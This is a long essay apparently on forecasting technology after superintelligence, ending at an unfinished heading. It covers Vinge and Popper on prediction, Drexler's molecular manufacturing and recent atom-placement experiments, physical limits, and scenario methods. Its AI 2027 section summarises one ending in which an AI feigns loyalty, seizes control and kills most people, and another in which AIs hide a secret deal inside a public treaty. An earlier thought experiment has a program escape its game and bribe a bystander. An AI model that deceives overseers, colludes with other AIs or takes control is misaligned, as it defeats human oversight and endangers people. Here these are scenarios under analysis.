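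One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that there is nothing special about being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20 °C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. Yudkowsky's own second example is similar. When a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, he can predict that they will arrive but not where they will turn.

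The commenter is right that the pattern doesn't require superior intelligence. It occurs whenever something steers towards a known target and adjusts on the way. But in the commenter's examples, more information about the circumstances would make the actions easier to predict. A passenger with a map and a traffic report could predict most of a driver's turns, and a good weather forecast would help predict when the heating will come on. Such information doesn't remove the unpredictability that comes from superior intelligence. A chess player can see the whole board and still can't predict Deep Blue's moves.

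### Noughts and crosses, chess and engineering

Vinge's Principle applies only in domains rich enough for a better player to find something new, and tic-tac-toe is too simple. You might not guess which of the nine squares a superintelligence would choose first, but you can be sure it won't beat you if you play correctly. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the game is closed off from everything else. He imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Its options would then include actions anywhere in the world, which are much harder to predict than moves on the board.

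Chess becomes much simpler near the end of a game. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can play these perfectly by looking up the answer. On a full board, people can't predict a strong program's moves, but they can predict that it will beat them. That prediction depends on the opponent. If Deep Blue played an identical copy of itself, its skill would give an observer no reason to favour either side. Today's best programs draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions.

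Engineering is much more open-ended than chess, because nobody has a complete list of the possible parts and people are still discovering the rules. Suppose someone asks a superintelligence for the lightest bridge that can carry a given load. People could confidently predict that its bridge would be at least as light as theirs, but not its shape or materials. They couldn't predict a large improvement unless there was room for one, since some designs are already close to the limit. Large power transformers, for example, pass on more than 99 per cent of the energy they receive, so not even a superintelligence could raise their output by much more than 1 per cent.

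All these forecasts also depend on knowing the goal. If somebody secretly changed Deep Blue so that it tried to lose, you might give every move the same probability as before, but your forecast of the result would be wrong. A chess program's goal is easy to state, but a superintelligence told to "make the world better" would be much harder to forecast, even if it were certain to succeed.

### What remains when the goal is unknown

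Forecasters can still predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its goal, because many different goals require the same means. Nearly any large project needs energy, materials and a way to move them around. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same intermediate ones.

Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. Its builders seem to have chosen metal pipes for their rigidity and superconducting cables to carry power efficiently. Engineers could conclude that somebody very capable had designed the machine, although they couldn't tell what it was for. If they also watched it run, and everything it did had the same kind of result, they might guess that this result was the goal and expect more of it.

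The engineers can do this only because they already know about pipes and superconductors. In 1900 nobody had discovered superconductivity, so the metal in the cables would have seemed an odd choice. If the aliens used physics that people don't know, the machine might make as little sense to us as the air conditioner did to Yudkowsky's eleventh-century householder. Instrumental convergence therefore helps more in predicting what an agent will need than in predicting which devices it will use to get it.

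Agents with large, long-lasting aims are the most likely to converge on these intermediate goals. A system that wanted only to answer one easy question and switch itself off would have little use for more energy or intelligence. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far in calling the goals universal, and in suggesting that they all reduce to a drive to become the most intelligent agent possible.

Bostrom is also more confident than Vinge. He predicts, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that if several were competing, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics. He also thinks that people could predict the result in more detail by asking what the superintelligence's creators are likely to value. Each plausible set of values would have its own ideal arrangement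 of matter, and the world would probably settle into one of these. This method depends on the creators passing on their values to the superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't show that they would. Even if they did, we could predict much more about where the world would end up than about the inventions used to get there. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests starting by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid.

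These arguments support some technological forecasts much better than others. A superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal would want cheaper energy and faster computers, but it would cure Alzheimer's disease only if it, or the people directing it, wanted to.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had another reason for thinking that people can't predict future discoveries, which doesn't require anyone to be smarter than anyone else. He was attacking "historicism", the belief that people can discover laws or trends in history and use them to predict its future course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, quotes Popper's summary, which begins with these steps:

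1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. People can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how their scientific knowledge will grow.
3. They therefore can't predict the future course of history.

Popper concludes that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

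Popper thought the second step almost obvious, since nobody can know today what they will only know tomorrow. If you plan to check the lottery results tomorrow, you know today that you will learn the winning numbers, but not what they are. He also gave a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict all its own future results.

The third step is too broad if it covers every kind of forecast. Popper accepted this and agreed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. New knowledge can make a forecast wrong only if it affects what is being forecast.

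Vinge's argument depends on a difference in ability, so it doesn't apply between equals. Two people who are equally good at arithmetic can easily predict each other's answers. Popper's argument does apply between equals, and would also apply to a superintelligence that tried to predict its own discoveries, because it could predict one in full only by making it early. But it doesn't rule out an outsider who already knows more predicting what others will discover. A teacher can often say what her pupils will work out next term. Similarly, by proving results first, a superintelligence might predict which ones human mathematicians would prove next year.

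Popper's argument means that detailed forecasts of inventions would fail even if human scientists went on making all the discoveries. A superintelligence would make the problem worse. If it made a century of progress in ten years, someone forecasting ten years ahead would have to anticipate as much new knowledge as someone in 1925 trying to describe 2025. It could also discover things people would never have thought of.

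### A treatment and the way it works

Neither argument rules out predicting that a discovery will be made. In *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that people may be able to predict that science will solve a problem, but not how, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail could make it now. He connects this with a general trade-off between detail and security, in which less detailed claims are more secure. You might estimate that a tree is 25 feet tall, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards tall.

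For the same reason, it is safer to forecast that a disease will have a treatment than to forecast how the treatment will work. Suppose ten possible approaches each have an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a treatment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. A smarter researcher would improve the odds for these approaches and also try some that aren't on the list. That would make a treatment more likely, but it would also make it harder to guess which approach the researcher would end up using.

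A forecaster can be right that a cure will come but wrong about how it will work. In 1975 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Somebody who correctly predicted a lasting cure by 2000 would probably have expected a better way to reduce acid. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most ulcers to a bacterium, and doctors now cure them with antibiotics. Few people in 1975 were asking which infection caused ulcers, which illustrates Rescher's point that forecasters may not even know what questions future scientists will ask.

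The better people understand a disease, though, the more of a future treatment's mechanism they can predict. In 1948 the paediatrician Janet Watson suggested that babies with sickle cell disease have few symptoms at first because they still have the fetal form of haemoglobin. A forecaster at the time could have predicted that a future treatment would restore this form in adults, as the CRISPR medicine for the disease does, but not that doctors would use a tool taken from bacteria to do it.

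A forecast that a treatment will exist can still fail, because a treatment may be impossible, people might not ask for one, or trials may take longer than the forecaster allowed. Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can be confident only that a smarter agent will find a solution if one exists and the agent is looking for it.

Amodei's medical forecasts are mostly of the safer kind, because he doesn't say how most of the treatments will work. Bostrom's 2009 list names particular technologies, such as molecular manufacturing. He says only that a superintelligence could develop them, which may well be true. Whether it would use them is much harder to predict, because it might find a better way to do the same job.

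## What physical law says about technologies not yet built

Whether a superintelligence could develop molecular manufacturing is a question about physics, so people can investigate it without guessing what else a superintelligence might invent. Nobody can predict which design a superintelligence would choose, but a sound human design sets a minimum for what it could achieve.

### Exploratory engineering

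The engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. In ordinary engineering, according to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering*, a design leads to a product, whereas an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future factory could produce. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a device and the job it has to do.
2. Use only well-tested physics, and leave out any effect that scientists don't understand well, however promising it is.
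3. Choose parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, even if nobody can make them yet or other parts would perform better.
4. Leave wide margins, so that the device would still work if several estimates were wrong.
5. If the device works on paper, conclude that at least this much is possible.

Drexler (2013) explains the reason for the third step in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*. Stiff molecular structures are among the hardest to make but the easiest to model, because small errors in a simulation barely change the predicted behavior. An engineer who wanted to build something soon would use flexible molecules, such as proteins, whose behavior is much harder to predict.

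Drexler's favourite precedent is the rocket. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning kerosene gives an exhaust speed of about 3.3 kilometres per second, so the starting mass must be e^(9.4 ÷ 3.3), or about 17, times the final mass. Fuel and oxygen then make up 94 per cent of the rocket. If engines and tanks need another 8 per cent, a single-stage rocket can't reach orbit. A two-stage rocket can, because it drops its empty first stage after gaining half the required speed. Each stage supplies 4.7 kilometres per second, which takes 76 per cent of the rocket's mass when that stage ignites. After another 8 per cent for engines and tanks, 16 per cent is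 left, so two stages put 2.6 per cent of the launch mass into orbit. The rocket could still carry some payload if its engines and tanks weighed almost three times as much as estimated.

Nobody could build a rocket capable of reaching orbit in the early twentieth century. But engineers understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, as Drexler points out in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). Those who studied the problem were confident that orbital flight was possible, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. Solar sails, which Drexler worked on early in his career, are another successful prediction. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (2015) mentions an upcoming test flight of an American sail, but Japan had already flown one in 2010.

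The method is less reliable when engineers overlook a way for the device to fail, because a wide margin protects a design only against errors in the quantities they considered. Physicists who designed fusion reactors in the early 1950s also relied on well-tested laws, but the plasma leaked out of their magnetic fields far faster than they had calculated.

### Drexler's molecular factory

Drexler's own main case is molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger machines, which would join them into larger parts until the product was big enough to pick up. Drexler worked out the details in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy lists the book's main results, which include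 these:

| Quantity | Calculated performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each device | Over a million operations a second | |
| Output | A 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds | Less than three hours |
| Growth | Production equipment doubles in under 10,000 seconds | More than eight doublings a day |
| Strength of materials | Over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | About 100 times ordinary structural steel |
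| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions per joule | |

The small size and high speed of the devices make the output figure more plausible. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so making one in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each performing a million operations per second and adding one atom per operation. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts one robot arm in the book at 4 million atoms. If made of carbon, 5 × 10¹⁵ of these arms would weigh less than half a gram, and in four seconds each could handle as many atoms as it contains. Drexler attributes the speed to size, since a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

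Heat is the obvious danger, since molecules at room temperature constantly shake. Drexler therefore requires an energy barrier of at least 50 times the typical thermal energy against any unwanted change. By a standard estimate, one such barrier would fail about once in 25 years, whereas a barrier of 30 times the thermal energy would fail every two seconds. Even so, a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each with just one barrier of the minimum height, would suffer millions of failures a second. It would need higher barriers or a way to work around broken parts, and Drexler's design includes spare parts for this purpose.

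### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these ideas was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a reaction would mean holding every nearby atom, and there isn't room for that many manipulators. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would stick to the manipulator and not come off where they should.

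Drexler replied in an open letter, and he and Smalley then exchanged the letters collected in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) guide reactions without them. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring two molecules together in the right position.

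Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it against Drexler. He argued that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. For a machine that works in a vacuum, he said, chemists know of no tools that control reactions as finely as enzymes do. Drexler answered that a machine could replace the water and random motion of a cell by positioning molecules, keeping them apart until they should react. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm can force two molecules to react, but said that they would usually react in the wrong way. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

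Drexler was right about the fingers, which were never part of his design. Smalley was also wrong about water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. But his point about the list was good, and only experiments could answer it.

### The National Academies' verdict

The US Congress asked for a review, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, and compared his work with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper and with studies of space elevators. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

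Drexler later cited the review alongside his claim that conservative analysis shows such factories to be possible, without mentioning this conclusion. But Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. The disagreement is mainly about how far to trust a calculation when nobody has built the parts. Tsiolkovsky could rely on centuries of experience with fireworks and pumps, whereas in 2006 hardly anyone had performed even one reaction of the kind Drexler needed.

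### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

A company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies, has now performed hundreds of these operations. It uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the company's inverted version, a flat silicon chip moves over molecules standing upright on a surface below, and each molecule serves as both tip and tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how one such molecule removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the chip.

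In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms as well. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used tools that each carry a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pulses of voltage remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a reactive site.
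2. Another pulse removes the tool's iodine.
3. With the voltage off, the chip moves towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. The chip pulls away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

This produced the intended result in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers also drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and extended some pairs into chains of four. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon, a similar tool left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, which worked in all 163 attempts. It had shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair.

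Smalley was wrong about these reactions. Once the researchers had prepared the site or redesigned the tool, a simple push and pull in a vacuum gave the intended product over 90% of the time, without fingers, water or an enzyme. So far, though, researchers have added only a few reactions to his short list.

The results are also far from manufacturing. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, a structure that took 100 steps would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 2 per cent, while a part with a million atoms would need a failure rate near one in a million or a good way to correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues corrected a few mistakes by removing stray silicon atoms. Most of the work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The researchers also scanned the chip after each small movement, so one reaction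 must take minutes, whereas Drexler's devices would do a million in a second.

### Whether possible means soon

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law allows Drexler's factories. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he objects that exploratory engineering shows what is possible but gives little indication of when it might be built. Drexler's calculations are equally consistent with a few more centuries of steady progress and with much slower progress lasting millennia. Hanson thinks Drexler shows that mature factories could work fast and then assumes that they would arrive fast. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but this didn't mean that the first country to industrialise would soon have them.

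Two historical cases support him. Sputnik came 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* mentions that the basic idea of the electrical relay dates from the 1820s and the idea of a mechanical stored-program computer from a few years later. Engineers did not build a general-purpose computer from relays until about 1940.

Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, leaving one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. A reader replied that such an estimate makes sense if people do the research, but that machine intelligence could make the research much faster. If machines worked ten times as fast throughout, the 60 to 240 years would become 6 to 24.

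This reply is strong where the delay is in working out what to build. People did not need to wait a century to combine relays with stored programs, and a superintelligence would hardly have overlooked the idea for that long. It could also search for better tool molecules by simulation. But chemists or robots must still make each tool and try it out. AI has begun to help with this too. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. The first factory would take the longest, because until it existed researchers would have to build everything with microscopes.

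### Upper limits on computing and energy

A working design shows that at least some level of performance is possible, and physical law can also show that nothing could exceed another. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip from 2024 uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit calculation. If such a calculation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so the energy used per calculation could fall by a factor of more than 100,000 before reaching the limit.

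Drexler's logic gates would release less than 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below Landauer's limit, but that limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, avoids most erasures but needs extra memory and runs more slowly. Engineers who treated Landauer's figure as the minimum for all computing would overestimate the energy required, so the assumptions behind a physical limit need as much care as those behind a design.

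In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could be if only fundamental physics limited it. He took one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with energy E can pass from one distinguishable state to another:

operations per second ≤ 2E ÷ (πħ)

If all the mass serves as energy, E is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The computer would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, and Lloyd did not suggest that anyone could build it. Drexler's compact parallel computer would carry out about 10²¹ instructions a second. The speed of the best computer that anyone could build lies somewhere between those two numbers, and we can't work out where from current physics.

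The nearest large limit on energy use is the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what people use now. Energy use would reach this level in about 1,000 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, or in about 110 years if it doubled every two and a half years, as in one estimate for the industrial explosion.

### Mercury, the Sun and other galaxies

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used exploratory engineering to ask how far a civilisation could spread. Their design starts by taking apart the planet Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors. The first collectors power machines that mine Mercury and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors, which power more mining. The main assumptions are:

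- The project starts with one square kilometre of collectors.
- The collectors use a third of the sunlight that reaches them.
- A tenth of the energy for launching material does useful work, and half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into working collectors takes five years.
- Machines do all the work without people.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. Energy would hardly be an obstacle by then, because pulling the planet apart takes only as much energy as the Sun releases in about 80 minutes.

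The swarm would then power launchers that fire small self-copying probes at other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies will always be out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 per cent of the speed of light. They estimated that launching them all would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about six hours.

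The design has ample energy to spare, but it depends heavily on its last assumption. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and the smallest probe in the design carries only 30 grams, a payload so small that it would probably require something like Drexler's factory. Living cells prove that self-copying machines can exist, but not that one could survive a journey of hundreds of millions of years and then start an industry. The fastest probes would also need antimatter rockets to slow down. The design is therefore much weaker evidence than Tsiolkovsky's rocket, because most of the rocket's individual parts were similar to devices that already worked.

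### Technological maturity

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for the end of this process. He defines it as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines life in such a world. These are some of the abilities he attributes to a mature civilisation, with the kind of support each one has:

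| Ability | Evidence that it is possible |
|---|---|
| Machine superintelligence | Brains prove that general intelligence is possible, and AI already exceeds people in some fields |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | A detailed design and a few working reactions |
| Self-copying space probes | An outline design and the example of living cells |
| Cures for all diseases and reversal of ageing | No known law forbids them, but nobody has a design |
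| Uploading of human minds | No known law forbids it, but nobody knows how much detail a copy needs |
| Precise control of mood, personality and learning | Drugs and electrodes already change these crudely |

Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* gives the examples of nanobots that could exercise people's bodies while they slept and AI that could edit a new skill directly into the brain. A worked design would support such claims much more strongly than the absence of a physical law forbidding them. No known physical law rules out reversing ageing, for example, but biologists can't list everything that a treatment would have to repair.

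Even if all the abilities in the table are possible, a civilisation might not acquire them. Drexler's general rule, quoted in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, is that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law". Bostrom's more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, is that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Both are generalisations from history, and some examples fit, such as large power transformers, which are close to perfectly efficient. But supersonic passenger flights stopped in 2003, and nobody landed on the Moon in the 50 years after 1972.

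Anyone who believes that a civilisation will reach maturity therefore needs support for at least three claims. The civilisation has to survive, including the period when it has dangerous machines and little experience with them. It has to keep funding research after its ordinary wants are satisfied. And it has to be able to reach each ability through a series of practicable steps, because both evolution and engineers can miss a good design if no partial version of it is useful.

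Searching for designs also has limits. A small protein of 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ sequences, while Lloyd has estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. No civilisation could try every sequence. It would have to rely on theory or luck, and might never find some excellent designs. Bostrom's word "feasibly" allows for this, but it makes maturity hard to recognise. A civilisation could compare its computers with Landauer's limit, but if it went a century without finding better medicines, it might not know whether none were possible or its researchers were stuck.

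### What anyone would choose to build

A mature civilisation would still build only part of what it could. From 1958 to 1965, American engineers worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Known physics supported the idea, but a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and funding soon ended. The ban was fairly easy to enforce because such explosions are hard to hide. A ban on desktop factories that could make weapons would be much harder to enforce. Drexler has suggested to Open Philanthropy that such factories could be designed to make only a limited range of products, which would help if nobody could build one without those limits.

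Competition, however, might lead a country to build a technology it would prefer nobody to have. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler warned that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

People's values also affect which technologies they use. Climbers who could take a helicopter up a mountain still walk, because the helicopter would defeat the purpose. Similarly, someone who wants to learn the piano by practising has no use for a machine that edits the skill into the brain. *Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia* from the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without the usual technology, where a climber who fell would really die. It also raises the possibility that a utopia would have its own Amish, who would farm by hand and go hungry if the crop failed.

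Bostrom calls a world "plastic" if its inhabitants can reshape it almost however they like. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that such a world would last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that evolution requires only that traits be inherited and that they affect how fast their owners reproduce. An AI system that could copy itself and pass on a stable design would start a lineage. If its copies multiplied faster than they died, they would use up more and more resources, and even beings with no wish to reproduce would have to compete with them. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets, for example, would have to compete for it with thousands of other superintelligences that had different plans.

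Expansion into space would only delay this. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so between its 10,000th and 20,000th year that volume could become at most eight times larger. Over the same period, a population that doubled every century would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Schwitzgebel does not assume that the competition would be violent, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He thinks it would at least give people and machines something difficult to do, which is what Bostrom fears a solved world would lack.

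A government or group of AI systems that already controlled most resources might prevent this by limiting who could reproduce. Schwitzgebel guesses that such arrangements would be unstable, because one successful lineage would be enough to restart the competition. That depends on how well the authorities, who would have superintelligent help, could detect a new lineage while it was small. Digital copying can also be almost free of errors, so a lineage with a rule against unlimited growth need not lose it through copying, although somebody could still create a new lineage without the rule.

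Astronomy offers a little evidence about whether fast-growing lineages escape control. If they often did, astronomers might expect to find galaxies where one had captured most of the starlight and given it off as heat. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies found no clear case. Other civilisations may have controlled their growth or never become able to expand. They may also be so rare that none has arisen within view, in which case we can't infer from the survey what ours would do.

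## How futurists construct and test scenarios of the period after superintelligence

Physics limits what a civilisation could ever build, but nobody can derive from it which machines would come first or who would own them. Writers who describe the years after superintelligence need other ways to fill in these details. Some tell a story with dates. Some change one fact about the world and apply ordinary economics. Others work backwards from a future they would like, or ask what people will still want when they can have almost anything.

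### AI 2027: a story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario that gives dates for its events (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company whose AI far surpasses people in every field by 2028. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and later added a second, more hopeful ending.

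In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI takes control while pretending to be loyal. By mid-2028 its copies have been thinking at about 200 times human speed for six months, the equivalent of a century for them. New medicines arrive every week, though regulators are still slow to approve them. America and China set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 most diseases are curable and poverty ends. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun.

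In the hopeful ending, a small group of people keeps control of the AI. Fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029, and people begin to settle the solar system around 2030. The technology is much the same in both endings, so the scenario is mainly about who controls superintelligence and contains little about what it would discover.

The story's robot economy also expands faster than its own production figures would support. If robot production doubled every three months from the end of 2028, the zones would have made about 130 million robots by the spring of 2030, fewer than half the number of motor vehicles in the United States. Yet by then the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean". Even if it covered only 1 per cent of the ocean, there would be nearly three hectares for every robot. Factories and solar panels would take up some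 of that space, but filling it would require an extraordinary number of them.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have less confidence in the later chapters of "AI 2027". They call the forecast up to 2026 "substantially more grounded" because it mostly extends existing trends. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. They think this could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between about ten weeks and five years. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

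### Why detail costs probability

Each event that a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance for each step, it is 0.6 per cent.

People often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely, because detail makes it easier to imagine. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although the invasion and the break can't both happen unless the break does.

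The steps of a good scenario are rarely independent. If the first of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance and each later one has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50 per cent chance. An outcome can also be likely even if each route to it is unlikely, as when there are ten possible approaches to a treatment. Both endings of *AI 2027* include cures for many diseases, so that forecast depends on the assumptions the endings share but not on which ending is right.

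Scenario writers often defend improbable stories by saying that their purpose is to find possibilities others have overlooked. In the hopeful ending, for example, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a public treaty whose enforcement mechanism also enforces a secret deal between them. An official who gave this a 1 per cent chance might still decide that AI systems should not design the equipment that verifies their own treaty.

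This defence is fair when the writer doesn't present the story as likely and somebody could act on the possibility it reveals. A writer who asked readers to believe the dates can't fairly use the defence once those dates turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can use it for the secret treaty but not for their timetable, because they write that "our goal is predictive accuracy".

### The Age of Em: ordinary economics with one change

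In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Drexler's timetable, describes a scenario without a plot. He supposes that computers can run detailed copies of particular human brains, then works out what standard economics and other established fields imply. An "em", short for emulation, thinks and feels like the person it came from, but its owner can copy it or run it faster.

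Hanson's most important prediction is that wages would collapse. Suppose an em engineer earns $100,000 a year and the computer that runs her costs $10,000. Her employer could gain up to $90,000 a year by making another copy, and so could every competitor. They would keep making copies until the wage fell to just above $10,000. Because employers would copy the best workers, Hanson expects most ems to come from fewer than a thousand people. Everyone else would have to live on investments or other income.

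In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson uses physics to predict where ems, or emulated human brains, would live. For an em that runs 1,000 times faster than a person, a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second feels like a tenth of a second. A signal travels at most 30 kilometres in that time, or 15 kilometres each way, so ems who work together would crowd into a few dense cities.

Robin Hanson bases his estimate of future growth on past jumps in the growth rate. Growth became roughly 250 times faster when farming replaced foraging, and about 60 times faster again with industry. The economy doubled about every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for such a bold prediction.

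The method's results are only as reliable as the assumption the writer changes and the ones the writer keeps. The AI systems of 2026 learned from text and code rather than being made from brain scans, so Hanson's predictions about how ems would make friends or retire have lost much of their basis. The argument about wages still holds, because it depends on employers being able to copy a worker cheaply, however that worker was made. It also depends on employers being free to make copies, so a law limiting the number of copies would keep wages higher.

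### Working backwards from a good outcome

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill describes two ways to prepare for superintelligence. One is to model what would follow from human-level AI, as he and Moorhouse did when they considered a century of progress happening in a decade. The other, which planners call backcasting, is to imagine a future that people would feel really good about and ask how they might fail to reach it.

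MacAskill's remarks about government are an example. Suppose a good future requires governments to make sound decisions while technology advances ten times faster than now. Officials would need AI advice as good as what companies have. Before they could use it, someone would have to settle how to handle data privacy and procurement, and how much political authority people are willing to give machines. MacAskill expects governments to be much slower at this than companies, so they would have to start before superintelligence exists. A forecaster who modelled only chips and research effort could easily miss the need to start early.

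Working backwards also shows which projects take the longest. MacAskill says an ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years. If people want the answer by 2100, somebody has to start the trial by 2030 or find a good substitute.

Backcasting is difficult because the writer has to know which future to work back from. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, says he has "no clue" what a good society of people and trillions of AI beings would look like, and calls the AI companies' vision of it "a void". He is clearer about the pace he would like. Economic growth of about 10 per cent a year would make the economy 2.6 times larger in a decade, whereas growth of 100 per cent a year would make it about 1,000 times larger. A desirable future may also be very unlikely. Backcasting can identify what that future requires, but somebody still has to estimate whether people will do it.

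### The Gentle Singularity: what people will still want

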